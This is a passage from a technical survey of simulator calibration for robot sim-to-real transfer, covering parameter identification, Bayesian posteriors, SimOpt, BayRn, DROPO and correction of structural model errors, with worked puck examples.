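Other errors cancel. If the speed sensor always reads 5 per cent high, the estimate of $\mu$ is about 10 per cent too high. The puck still reaches the target because the distance depends only on the ratio of the two launch speeds.

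### Least squares and possible bodies

With several launches, no value of $\mu$ will match every distance exactly, so the engineer looks for the smallest total squared error. When the predictions are linear in the parameters, a formula gives this least-squares fit directly. This is the case for the torques at a robot arm's joints, which are linear in ten numbers for each link: its mass, three products of mass and centre-of-mass position, and six terms for its resistance to rotation. If $\phi$ is the list of these numbers, $\tau$ the recorded torques and $Y$ a matrix computed from the recorded motion, then

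$$\hat\phi=(Y^{\top}Y)^{-1}Y^{\top}\tau .$$

This method suits an arm that has torque sensors and moves smoothly without touching anything. It needs the joints' accelerations, which engineers usually have to derive from noisy position readings.

The formula treats the ten numbers as free, so noise can push them to values that no object could have. A light link that hardly moved during the trial may come out with a negative mass, and the simulator will then accelerate it in the opposite direction to any force on it. Requiring positive mass and positive moments of inertia doesn't exclude every impossible answer, as *Identification of Fully Physical Consistent Inertial Parameters using Optimization on Manifolds* (2016) points out. Since $I_{xx}$ is the sum of $y^2+z^2$ over all the mass in the body, and the other two moments have the same form,

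$$I_{xx}+I_{yy}=I_{zz}+2\int z^2\,dm\;\ge\; I_{zz}.$$

Moments of 1, 1 and 3 are all positive, but no arrangement of matter has them.

*Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) combines these conditions in a four-by-four "pseudo-inertia" matrix,

$$J=\int \begin{pmatrix} r\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r^{\top} & 1\end{pmatrix}dm ,$$

where $r$ is the position of each bit of mass. All its eigenvalues are positive if and only if some three-dimensional spread of positive mass could produce the ten numbers. Because $J$ is linear in those numbers, the restricted problem remains convex, which means that a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

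Engineers can also use the link's known shape as a constraint. *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact* (2024) requires the mass to fit inside an ellipsoid around the link and prevents it from shrinking to a point. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) instead writes the quantities that must be positive as exponentials, so that a search program can vary the underlying numbers freely without producing impossible values. All these constraints help most when there is little data, but many values that satisfy them are still wrong.

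### Predicting one step or the whole run

To fit a recording of motion, the engineer has to decide how far ahead the simulator should predict. In one-step fitting, the simulator starts from each recorded state and predicts only the next one. In multi-step fitting, it starts from one recorded state and predicts several steps ahead, basing each later prediction on the previous one.

One-step fitting is fast because a computer can process all the steps in parallel. *Model structures and fitting criteria for system identification with neural networks* (2019) notes that the method usually gives accurate results on noise-free data. *Grammar-based Representation and Identification of Dynamical Systems* (2018) adds that if the equations have the right form and the only noise is a fresh random disturbance at each step, the parameters with the smallest one-step error are also the most probable.

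Sensor noise violates that condition. Suppose an object coasting through water keeps 99 per cent of its speed at each step, and the variance of the sensor noise is a tenth of the mean squared speed. Regressing each speed reading on the one before estimates the fraction kept as $0.99/1.1$, or 0.90, no matter how long the recording is. After ten steps, the simulated object would have 35 per cent of its speed left, while the real one would have 90 per cent. Fitting the whole run avoids this bias, because a simulation using 0.90 would visibly disagree with the recording after a few steps.

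But long predictions make the search harder. *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification* (2019) shows that how smoothly the error varies with the parameters depends on the length of the simulation and on how quickly the effect of earlier states fades. In a frictionless pendulum, that effect never fades. If the simulated period is 2.5 per cent too long, the simulated pendulum will be half a cycle behind the real one after 20 swings. A small change to the period in either direction may then reduce the error at that point, so a search that only accepts changes that reduce the error can settle on the wrong period.

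Many engineers compromise by cutting the recording into short segments and restarting the simulator from the recorded state at the beginning of each. Multiple shooting is a more elaborate version that also treats the starting states as unknowns and requires each simulated segment to end where the next begins.

### Searching with and without gradients

Most robot simulators include contacts, motor limits and other features that rule out a simple formula for the best-fitting parameters. Black-box search only requires running the simulator and scoring the result. In the cross-entropy method, a program draws a few dozen sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates the probe with each and keeps the best few. It then fits a new distribution to those sets and repeats. CMA-ES works similarly, but gives better candidates more weight and uses the direction of recent progress to adjust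 the spread and shape of the next batch. These methods suit simulators that run fast and have up to a few dozen unknown parameters.

*TuneNet* (Allevato and Short, 2019) trains a neural network to shorten the search. The network compares an observation from the simulator with one from the target system and estimates the difference between their parameters. If the simulated puck slides too far, for example, the network might estimate that the friction should be 0.08 higher. The program applies the correction, simulates again and repeats. The training examples all come from simulation, where the true difference is known. Allevato and Short report that the method worked even when the true values lay well outside the range used in training, and that it estimated real parameters well enough for a robot to perform a dynamic manipulation task.

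A differentiable simulator also calculates how its predictions would change with each parameter. If $s_{t+1}=f_\xi(s_t,a_t)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d\xi}=\frac{\partial f_\xi}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{d s_t}{d\xi}+\frac{\partial f_\xi}{\partial \xi}.$$

The first term carries forward the effect of the parameters on earlier states, and the second adds their direct effect on the current step. Working backwards through the same calculation gives the gradient for thousands of parameters with as much computation as a few simulations. The method is less reliable when a tiny change in a parameter determines whether two objects touch, because the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jump in the simulated motion.

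Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, compared gradient-based and evolutionary search on a real robot motor swinging a metal bar. They recorded only the commands and the joint's angle and speed, in 40-second training runs. Both methods fitted a motor model with three unknown parameters in about 1.4 minutes and reached the same average error on a new ten-second run, 8.73 milliradians (about half a degree). Gradients became useful when the team replaced this model with a neural network of 1,217 weights. The error fell to 7.54 milliradians after two minutes of training.

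The study's main baseline, a network trained on torques from a motor test stand, had an error of 14.20 milliradians. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the test-stand data covered only steady speeds, and the team had limited its braking tests after heavy loads damaged the motor shaft.

Kovalev and colleagues fitted their models to segments of three time steps, or 6 milliseconds. Changing the segment length from one step to four hardly affected the three-parameter model, whose error went from 9.49 to 8.74 milliradians. The neural network's error was 25.5 milliradians at two steps and 7.00 at four, so the more flexible model needed a more carefully chosen segment length.

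The team then fitted three joint parameters for a small walking robot called miniPi and trained a walking policy in the corrected simulator. In ten real runs of seven seconds, the robot travelled 1.64 m on average, compared with 1.12 m for a policy trained with the simulator's default motor values. It also veered 27 degrees off course instead of 109. These differences were much larger than the variation between runs. However, the baseline had neither calibration nor domain randomization, so the experiment can't show whether this calibration method is better than others. The calibrated robot also fell well short of its commands. If the team commanded 0.4 m/s, the limit in training, the robot would have travelled 2.8 m had it followed the command perfectly.

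### From a best fit to a distribution

All these methods return one set of values. A Bayesian method returns a posterior, which combines a prior distribution $p(\xi)$ over the parameters with the probability of the recording $x$ under each possible value:

$$p(\xi\mid x)\propto p(x\mid \xi)\,p(\xi).$$

A simulator can produce examples of $x$ for any $\xi$, but it usually provides no formula for $p(x\mid\xi)$. Likelihood-free methods do not need one. The simplest of them draws parameters from the prior, simulates the probe and keeps the values whose results are close to the real recording. For the puck, suppose the prior allows any friction from 0.1 to 1.0 and a simulated slide counts as close if it is within 3 cm of 0.68 m. About 3 per cent of the draws are kept, with values between 0.287 and 0.314. If there were five unknowns, each with the same chance of being close enough, only about one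 draw in 45 million would be kept.

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, avoid this waste by learning from every simulation. Their program draws many parameter sets $\xi_n$, runs the simulator with each and reduces each trajectory to a short list of statistics $x_n$. These are the mean and variance of the changes in state, and numbers describing how those changes line up with the robot's actions. A neural network or similar model then learns to map the statistics to a distribution over parameters, in the form of a weighted sum of bell curves:

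$$q_\phi(\xi\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(\xi\mid \mu_k(x),\Sigma_k(x)\big).$$

Training adjusts the model's weights $\phi$ to maximise the average of $\log q_\phi(\xi_n\mid x_n)$. This leads to the posterior because the posterior gives the proportion of simulated runs resembling $x$ that came from each parameter value. The engineer then feeds in the statistics of the real trajectory, and the model outputs a distribution over the parameters. If the program drew its parameters from a distribution other than the prior, it reweights the result by the ratio of the prior to that distribution.

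One test used CartPole, a standard problem in which a moving cart balances a pole. The mass and length of the pole were unknown, and the model learned from 1,000 simulations. The posterior had more than one peak because a light, long pole could fit the motion about as well as a heavy, short one.

A best fit would have produced only one of these poles, with no sign that the other existed. Averaging them could be worse, since a pole of intermediate mass and length might fit the recording less well than either. An engineer who can see both peaks can weigh the pole to find out which is right, or train a policy to handle both. The single bell curve that Chebotar and colleagues used for the drawer task could cover two separate peaks only by also covering the values between them.

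Ramos and colleagues scored each method by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true parameter. For the friction of a puck pushed by a simulated arm, the better version of BayesSim scored 2.39, about ten times the density under the flat prior. The simple accept-or-reject method scored 1.01, or two and a half times the prior. Other parameters were much harder to estimate. For the length of the CartPole pole, the same version of BayesSim gave the true value almost exactly the same density as the prior did. For one length in a two-link pendulum, every method did worse than the prior.

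All seven test problems were simulated, including the puck. The "real" recordings came from the same simulator, run at the true parameter values, so the simulator's equations were always correct. A recording from a physical robot may resemble none of the simulated runs, and the model could then return a narrow peak around the wrong parameter values.

### One pull on a slingshot

In *Sling2Sim2Real*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulated slingshot from one real trial. A robot arm pulled the rubber band back 40 cm and released it without a projectile, while a camera recorded the band's shape and a wrist sensor recorded the force. The recording lasted nine seconds. The team then fitted five parameters, including the band's stiffness and damping. A broad evolutionary search found five promising regions, and CMA-ES refined the best values in each.

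The fit compared the band's shape, the force at each moment and the total mechanical work. Without the work term, the average landing error for the softest band rose from 7.17 to 27.83 cm. Shape alone gives little information about how much energy a stretched band stores.

After training in the calibrated simulator, the real arm took five shots at each of three target distances. The table gives the landing errors in centimetres, with standard deviations.

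| Band | Target at 172.5 cm | Target at 192.5 cm | Target at 212.5 cm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 11.0 ± 2.0 | 1.0 ± 1.2 | 9.5 ± 4.3 | 7.17 |
| Medium | 15.5 ± 1.9 | 3.5 ± 2.0 | 23.5 ± 2.6 | 14.17 |
| Stiff | 35.5 ± 1.9 | 18.0 ± 1.9 | 3.5 ± 3.4 | 19.00 |

These are good results for a single pull, since moving the release point by 1 cm can shift the landing point by up to 30 cm. But most of the error was systematic. With the stiff band, shots at the nearest target missed by about 35 cm with a spread of only 2 cm. The stiff band had the largest average landing error despite having the closest match to its calibration recording.

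The fitted values are doubtful as measurements of the material. The stiff band pulled hardest on the sensor, at 16.7 newtons compared with 14.25 for the medium band, but its fitted stiffness was a third lower than the medium band's. Kang and colleagues suspect that the simulator models elastic objects inaccurately, and the fitted values may partly compensate for this.

The choice of what to compare also matters for robot arms. A small error in a shoulder angle becomes a much larger error in position at the end of a long arm. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) therefore matched both the joint angles and the motion of the gripper before generating about 200,000 simulated training runs. On average, the resulting policy completed 54.4 per cent of the steps in real household tasks, but the experiments did not include a version without calibration, so they do not measure how much calibration contributed.

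### Calibrating from video

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can compare a video of the real robot with one of the simulation and suggest which parameters to change. *VID2SID* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two real robots, a tendon-driven finger and a silicone tentacle. In each of ten rounds, the robot and the simulator carried out the same commands, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed new values. In one round, its output described the simulated finger as too slow and too heavily damped. It cut the friction parameter from 143 to 25 and the damping from 190 to 30, which reduced the error from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels.

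On finger movements not used for fitting, *VID2SID* had an average error of 10.9 pixels, against 12.1 for a simple search that adjusted one parameter at a time and 15.3 for CMA-ES. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because each method had only three starting points and the *VID2SID* errors ranged from 4.9 to 19.5 pixels. The simple search gave nearly the same error every time. For the tentacle in air, CMA-ES did slightly better. In water, all six methods ended with similar errors because the simulator's simplified drag could not reproduce the flow. The hardware tests measured how well the simulator predicted motion, and the team did not train a policy in it.

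The difference was clearer in simulated tests, where the true parameter values were known. The vision-language model's estimates were wrong by an average of 8.7 per cent for the finger and 12.4 per cent for the tentacle, while the other methods were off by 28 to 98 per cent. Yet the model's predictions for the tentacle were only 11 per cent more accurate than those of the best competing methods, because the errors in those methods' parameter values largely cancelled out.

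*Swim2Real* (Qiu, Walker and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 16 parameters of a robotic fish, using pool recordings at eight tail-beat frequencies. The model proposed a direction of change, and a program tried the full step, then half, then a quarter, stopping once the error fell. To check whether the proposals were better than chance, the team compared them with random directions and with versions that shuffled which parameter received which change. In a preregistered replication with fifty starting points, the average error over the course of the search was 63 mm lower with the model's proposals than with random directions, and 53 mm lower than with the shuffled versions. The proposals therefore contained some information about which parameters to change.

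That gave it a faster start, but at least one ordinary method ended with a better fit. In an earlier comparison with fifteen starting points, its final error averaged 59.9 mm, about a tenth of the fish's length, while one version of CMA-ES reached 54.7 mm and an adapted version of *VID2SID*, which used a fresh proposal from the model every time, reached 52.1 mm. *Swim2Real* also includes ten swims by the real fish, but the fish replayed commands from policies trained in an earlier simulator, so these swims don't test whether the new calibration would make it swim better.

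## Updating a range of simulators between real runs

A few real trials usually leave several sets of parameter values that fit the recordings about equally well. An engineer can train the policy in a simulator with the best-fitting values, or in a range of simulators around it. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, give two reasons for preferring the range. The best fit may be wrong because real data are scarce, and there may be no set of values that matches reality, because every simulator leaves something out. The width of the range is hard to choose because the range has to include behaviour like the real system's, but one policy has to cope with everything in it.

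### Too narrow and too wide

In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) trained policies to swing up and balance a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. Policies trained only on the data-sheet values did this very well in simulation but failed on the real device. Yet when the team later adapted the simulator to the real pendulum, the average masses and lengths all ended up within 5 per cent of the data sheet. More than half of the policies trained on randomly chosen ranges near the data-sheet values succeeded, without using any real data.

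Too wide a range causes other problems. When Chebotar and colleagues varied the cabinet's position too widely, the policy never learned to open the drawer. They add that an even wider range can break the physics simulation, as the robot's joints reach their limits.

A wide range can make a policy worse even when every case in it has a solution. Take the puck that has to slide 1.5 m, and suppose the robot must choose one launch speed without knowing the friction $\mu$. The speed that minimises the average squared miss satisfies

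$$\frac{v^2}{2g}=1.5\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/\mu]}{\mathbb{E}[1/\mu^2]} .$$

If the true friction is 0.30 and the robot trains at that value, the puck stops on the target. If the robot trains on values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, the best speed falls from 2.97 to 2.86 m/s and the puck stops 11 cm short. With values from 0.1 to 1.0, the puck stops 22 cm short. The puck would slide much too far on a slippery table, and limiting those large misses makes the policy less accurate in ordinary cases.

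The range should also capture how parameters depend on each other. Suppose a box weighs between 10 and 20 newtons, and the robot needs 6 newtons of force to push it steadily. The friction coefficient must then be between 0.3 and 0.6, with higher values for lighter boxes. If the engineer draws weight and friction independently, some simulated boxes will need only 3 newtons and others 12, although the recording has ruled out both. According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, the vast majority of methods draw each parameter independently.

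### SimOpt's loop

SimOpt is the method that Chebotar and colleagues used for the drawer. It looks for a distribution of parameters such that a policy trained on it behaves the same way in simulation as in reality. Testing every candidate distribution directly would mean training a new policy and running the real robot each time, so SimOpt improves one distribution step by step:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over the parameters, with a guessed mean and covariance.
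2. Train a policy in simulators drawn from this distribution.
3. Run the policy on the real robot and record the observations.
4. Draw thousands of parameter sets and run the same policy in a simulator with each.
5. Score each set by how much its simulated observations differ from the real ones.
6. Move the distribution towards the sets with the smallest differences, but only by a limited amount.
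7. Go back to step 2.

The score in step 5 adds up absolute and squared differences over the run:

$$D=w_1\sum_t\left|W(o_t^{\text{sim}}-o_t^{\text{real}})\right|+w_2\sum_t\left\|W(o_t^{\text{sim}}-o_t^{\text{real}})\right\|^2 .$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, and $W$ gives some measurements more weight than others. In the peg task, the peg's position had a weight of 1 and each joint angle 0.05. The program also smooths the differences over time, so a slight delay does not count as a large error.

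In step 4 the simulated robot follows the policy instead of replaying the real robot's commands. This helps when the sensors miss part of the state. A camera could track the peg, for example, but not the bend of the rope it hung from. In a simulated drawer test, the team left the cabinet's sideways position out of the score. Running the policy still produced useful updates, probably because the arm's movements depended on where the cabinet was.

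The limit in step 6 is a bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i\right)\le\epsilon .$$

For a single Gaussian parameter it equals

$$\frac{(\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_{i+1}^2}{\sigma_i^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma_{i+1}^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ now stands for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation. The second term is never negative. With $\epsilon=1$, the value in both real experiments, the mean can therefore move by at most $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, of the old standard deviations in one update. If the simulated friction has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the new mean cannot exceed about 0.37, even if the recordings fit best at 0.50.

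The update is bounded because the policy has only learned to act in simulators from the old distribution. In a very different simulator, it may fail because the conditions are unfamiliar, and comparing that failure with the real recording would provide little information about the parameters. Small steps keep the comparison within conditions the policy can handle, and retraining then extends that range.

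In practice the bound was fairly loose, because SimOpt made several updates from the same recordings before training a new policy. In the drawer experiment it made twenty, and the mean friction of the handle went from 0.001 to 2.13. That increase is three times the initial standard deviation and more than twice what a single update allows.

The peg experiment used a two-armed ABB Yumi robot and a hole tilted at 45 degrees. At first the robot missed the hole. After one round of calibration the peg came much closer but did not go in, because it had to enter at a slight angle. After another round it went in on 90 per cent of attempts.

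| | Swinging the peg | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the distribution | 35 | 26 |
| Rounds of calibration | 2 | 1 |
| Real rollouts for calibration | 6 | 3 |
| Updates of the distribution | 6 | 20 |
| Simulated samples | 57,600 | 192,000 |
| Successes in the final test | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Training the policy took about 7 minutes per round for the peg and 22 for the drawer, on a cluster of 64 graphics processors. The initial policies had also trained on a range of simulators, so the experiments show that moving the range helped, but not that keeping a range was better than training on its centre alone, because the team did not try that on the real robots.

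### Learning from scores

SimOpt depends on its current policy to gather useful data. Muratore and colleagues found that it solved the Furuta pendulum task in most cases but entered a "downward spiral" in others. The fit settled on extreme parameter values, the next policy was useless, and the poor data it recorded did not improve the next fit.

Their own method, BayRn, does not try to match recordings at all. It looks for the distribution whose policy gets the highest score on the real robot:

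$$\phi^*=\arg\max_{\phi}\;J^{\text{real}}\left(\theta^*(\phi)\right).$$

Here $\phi$ describes the distribution, usually by its means and variances, $\theta^*(\phi)$ is the policy trained on it, and $J^{\text{real}}$ is that policy's expected score in reality. Each evaluation requires training a policy and testing it in reality, so BayRn keeps the number of evaluations low by using Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untried distribution and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. BayRn then tries the distribution with the greatest expected improvement over the best score so far.

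This approach works even when the robot records nothing. In one task, a robot arm had to swing a ball on a 30 cm string into a cup only about twice as wide as the ball. The arm followed a timed sequence of commands and took no observations, which ruled out SimOpt. A person watched each attempt and entered 1 if the ball landed in the cup, 0.5 if it hit the rim and 0 otherwise. BayRn's policies transferred better than those trained on randomly chosen ranges or on the data-sheet values.

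The drawback is the number of real attempts. BayRn began with five distributions and could try up to fifteen more, with five real rollouts for each. The total could reach 100 scored attempts, compared with the three or six that SimOpt needed in its own experiments, although the tasks differed. A score also carries less information than a recording. If a policy does badly on the robot, its score doesn't show whether the simulator was wrong or the training in simulation had failed.

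In a simulated test with two unknown masses, BayRn's search for high scores ended within 1 per cent of one mass's true value and 4 per cent of the other's. But the method will select wrong values if they produce a better policy.

### Learning from recorded motion

The range can also come from recordings made before any training for the task. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) records the robot while a person guides it by hand or an existing policy moves it, then fits both the centre and the width of each parameter's distribution to the recordings.

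For each moment in the recording, DROPO sets the simulator to the real state $s_t$ and applies the recorded actions for one or more steps. It does this with many parameter sets drawn from the current distribution, which gives a cloud of predicted states with mean $\bar s$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The next real state $s$ then contributes

$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\det\Sigma+(s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)\right]$$

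to the total score, which CMA-ES maximises. If the range is too narrow, real states fall outside the cloud and the second term becomes very large. If the range is too wide, the first term grows.

Ordinary least squares gives no such reason to keep a range. The average error over a distribution can't be lower than the error at its best point, so a program that minimises the average will shrink the distribution to that point. DROID, an earlier method that fits fixed recordings by least squares, shrank its distribution in this way throughout Tiboni and colleagues' experiments. SimOpt has some protection because it collects new recordings from the real robot. A policy trained on a single point will usually behave differently on the robot than in simulation, and the mismatch shows up in the next recording.

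DROPO still needs an estimate of how much of the unexplained variation is sensor noise. A setting called $\epsilon$, unrelated to SimOpt's bound, adds a fixed amount of noise to $\Sigma$. If $\epsilon$ is too small, DROPO attributes sensor noise to varying parameters and makes the range too wide, and if it is too large, the range shrinks to a point. The team raised $\epsilon$ until the average prediction stopped getting noticeably more accurate.

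Both kinds of failure appeared in one experiment with a simulated one-legged robot. Tiboni and colleagues made the robot's torso 1 kg too light in the training simulator and let each method adjust only the masses of the other three parts. DROID chose a single value for each mass, and its policy did well in training but failed in the target simulator. BayesSim gave each mass a standard deviation of about 1.5 kg, and its policy hopped forward slowly and cautiously. DROPO's standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 kg, and its policies did almost as well as policies trained in the target simulator itself. DROPO's average masses were wrong, but together they partly made up for the light torso.

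The tests on real robots give less support for fitting the width of a range. In one, a robot arm used a hockey stick to hit a puck towards a target on a whiteboard, with five random shots as the calibration data. DROPO and DROID both did much better than randomly chosen ranges, but did not differ significantly from each other. Tiboni and colleagues suggest that a range helps little here because the robot cannot correct the shot once it has chosen its swing.

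A robot can correct its motion while pushing a box. The team filled one side of a box with steel bolts and the other with bubble wrap, guided the arm by hand for about 13 seconds, and calibrated five parameters from that single recording. DROPO's policies consistently beat those of the other methods and brought the box as close as 2 cm to the target. But its fitted ranges were extremely narrow, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a gram for the box's mass, for example. DROPO's and DROID's estimates of the centre of mass also differed by 4 cm in one direction, so DROPO's advantage probably came from centring its ranges on better values, not from their width.

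BayesSim did worse on the same recording. One version put the centre of mass more than 20 cm from the middle in each direction, well outside the box. The simulator moved it back to the edge, and some of the resulting policies still worked tolerably. Tiboni and colleagues blame the difference between the real recording and BayesSim's training data, which contained only simulated data.

The methods therefore ask for different things from a real trial:

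| Method | What the trial must provide | Must it attempt the task? | Real data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimOpt | Some recorded observations | Yes, using the latest policy | 3 rollouts per round, for 1 or 2 rounds |
| BayRn | A score | Yes, using the latest policy | Up to 100 rollouts |
| DROPO | Motion detailed enough to reset the simulator at each step | No | One 13-second run, or 5 shots |
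| BayesSim | Motion from a policy or command sequence that the simulator can repeat | No | The same 13-second run |

The middle column matters to the dispute about AI risk. An observer would see repeated, mostly imperfect attempts at the final task during BayRn's calibration, but an arm moving a box around during DROPO's data collection.

Going back to the robot can correct an early mistake by providing new information, which a fixed recording cannot do. In *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (2022), Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO on four simulated robots. They found that the quality of each intermediate policy limited SimOpt and BayRn. For instance, if an arm misses the object it should have touched, the trial gives SimOpt no information about that object. DROID and DROPO avoided this problem but sometimes failed when they replayed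 recorded commands in the simulator.

### Ranges set without real data

Several methods with similar names also change the range during training, but take no measurements from the real system. ADR can stand for adaptive, active or automatic domain randomization, and only the adaptive method uses real data to set the range.

Active domain randomization compares the policy's behaviour in many randomized simulators with its behaviour in a reference simulator. It then concentrates training on parameter values that make the behaviour easy to distinguish from the reference, which tend to be the difficult ones. Automatic domain randomization widens the range of each parameter until the policy's simulated score drops by more than a set amount. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, according to the review by Muratore and colleagues. DORAEMON (domain randomization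 via entropy maximization) makes the parameter distribution as broad as it can while keeping the success rate in simulation above a chosen level.

These methods show how much variation a policy can handle. That helps with unsolvable cases, and a wide enough range may happen to cover the real system. But they do not show where in the range the real system lies, or whether it is in the range. If the real friction is lower than the policy can tolerate, its simulated scores will not show this.

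### Policies that adapt while running

A policy can also estimate the system's properties while it runs. Kumar and colleagues introduced rapid motor adaptation for legged robots in 2021. Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy receives a short list of numbers that summarises the simulator's true parameters, such as friction and payload, and learns to adjust its gait to them. In the second, another network learns to estimate this summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. The two networks then run together on the real robot. If its feet start to slip, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts the gait without further training.

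The deployment then serves as the trial, so nobody has to run a separate one. But the robot gets the information only after it has started to move. This suits walking, where the robot can often recover from one bad step, but would not help with a single shot at a puck. The networks were also trained on only some kinds of variation and may respond badly to others.

Yu and Liu's Neural Fidelity Calibration (NFC) retrains the policy during deployment. A detector compares the robot's last two seconds of motion with a sample of normal motion. If they differ too much, NFC infers a new posterior over the simulator's parameters and trains the policy in simulators with parameters drawn from it. This training takes about 0.2 seconds on average. Updating the network that infers the posterior takes another 1.75 seconds, while the robot continues to drive.

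NFC produces the posterior by flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into plausible parameter values. During training, the program pairs a random vector $\psi_0$ with the parameters $\psi_1$ that produced a simulated recording. It draws a straight line between them,

$$\psi_k=(1-k)\,\psi_0+k\,\psi_1,\qquad 0\le k\le 1,$$

and teaches a network to predict the direction $\psi_1-\psi_0$ from the current point and the recording. To draw from the posterior for a real recording, the program starts with fresh noise and follows the predicted directions. In simulated tests on five robots with 9 to 39 unknown physical parameters, this gave the true values a higher probability density than any of the competing methods did.

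The posterior can still be too wide for training. If it includes both very slippery and very sticky ground, the robot may slide helplessly in some simulators and get stuck in others, and learn little from either. NFC therefore lets another network shrink the range separately for each parameter:

$$\tilde x=\bar x+g\odot(x-\bar x).$$

Here $x$ is a draw from the posterior, $\bar x$ is the average draw, and $g$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each parameter. A value of 1 keeps the full range, and values near 0 shrink it almost to the average. The network learns to choose values of $g$ that increase the policy's reward in simulation. This makes learning easier, but the network can raise the reward by removing hard cases that the real robot may meet. Yu and Liu acknowledge that the procedure has no statistical guarantee.

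They tested NFC on a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a broken front-left axle. The robot had to drive a figure of eight, 3 m across, on snow, mud and wet grass. Each controller made nine attempts on each of three outdoor courses. The reported percentages correspond to these totals:

| Method | Successes out of 27 |
|---|---|
| NFC, in full | 19 |
| NFC without corrections for errors in the simulator and terrain map | 14 |
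| Posterior from a BayesSim-style network | 13 |
| Single best fit from CMA-ES | 12 |
| Learned model of the dynamics, updated from real data | 11 |
| Conventional motion planner | 8 |
| Policy retrained directly on real data | 7 |

The difference between 19 and 7 is very unlikely to be chance, so retraining in a calibrated simulator beat retraining on the robot's limited experience. The evidence for using a range instead of a single best fit is much weaker. The BayesSim-style posterior had one more success than the best fit, and NFC's own posterior, without the corrections, had only two more. The corrections appear to have added more, though a gap like the one between 19 and 14 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. On flat laboratory floors, every method completed every run, and the methods differed mainly in how smoothly the robot drove.

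Some of the inferred values made physical sense. NFC estimated the front-left wheel's damping at about zero, as expected for a wheel with a broken axle. But the team could not measure the true values, and Yu and Liu warn that a short recording may not determine them uniquely. The detector flagged the broken axle in every outdoor and indoor run. It is less suited to gradual wear, because slow changes make little difference between one two-second window and the next.

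## Finding and correcting errors in the simulator's form

Most of the methods so far assume that some setting of the parameters makes the simulator behave like the real system. A few trials can then be enough, because they are needed only to identify that setting. When the simulator has a structural error, no such setting exists. The fitting program still returns one, and the simulator may then match the recorded trials perfectly. Experts may not agree on the right form for a model of an economy or an epidemic, but structural errors can occur even in a model of something as simple as a sliding puck.

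### A puck with the wrong friction law

Suppose the friction on the puck increases with its speed. The true coefficient is $0.2+0.05v$, with $v$ in metres per second, but the simulator treats it as a constant. A puck launched at speed $v_0$ really slides

$$d=\int_0^{v_0}\frac{v\,dv}{g\,(0.2+0.05v)}=\frac{20}{g}\left[v_0-4\ln\left(1+\frac{v_0}{4}\right)\right].$$

A puck launched at 2 m/s as a probe slides 0.77 m. The engineer uses the constant-friction formula to calculate a coefficient of 0.264 from this distance, and the simulator then reproduces the probe exactly. For a target 1.5 m away, the simulator gives a launch speed of 2.79 m/s, but the real puck stops at 1.37 m, about 8.5 per cent short. For a target 6 m away, it gives 5.58 m/s, and the puck stops at 4.25 m, 29 per cent short. The true coefficient never rose above 0.3 during the probe, but it is 0.48 at the start of the 6 m shot.

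Repeating the probe makes the engineer more confident without making the shot more accurate. If each measured slide has a random error of about 3 cm, the average of a hundred slides has an error of about 3 mm. The engineer would then calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the long shot will land within 5 cm of the target, but it misses by 1.75 m.

A probe at a different speed is more useful. At 1 m/s the puck slides 0.219 m, which corresponds to a constant coefficient of 0.233. Since this differs from 0.264, the engineer may decide to let friction vary with speed. The extra friction could be proportional to the speed or, as with air drag, to its square. Each law has two unknowns, so either can match both probes exactly.

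| Friction law in the simulator | Probes it matches exactly | Where a shot aimed at 1.5 m stops | Where a shot aimed at 6 m stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 m/s | 1.37 m | 4.25 m |
| Constant plus a term in $v^2$ | 1 and 2 m/s | 1.59 m | 12.4 m |
| Constant plus a term in $v$ (correct) | 1 and 2 m/s | 1.50 m | 6.00 m |

Both two-part laws improve on constant friction for the near target, but the wrong one is much worse than constant friction for the far target. The engineer cannot choose between the laws from the two stopping distances alone. Knowing that the table has a thin film of oil on it might help, because drag from such a film is roughly proportional to speed.

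Fitting the extra unknown also requires more accurate measurements. Even if the engineer has chosen the correct law, measuring the slower slide as 1 cm too long makes the long shot overshoot by about 72 cm. If friction were constant, a 1 cm error in the 2 m/s probe would move the same shot by only 8 cm.

### Adding a discrepancy term

In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to calibrate a simulator while admitting that its form is wrong. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, write the model as

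$$y(x)=\eta\,f(x,\xi)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon .$$

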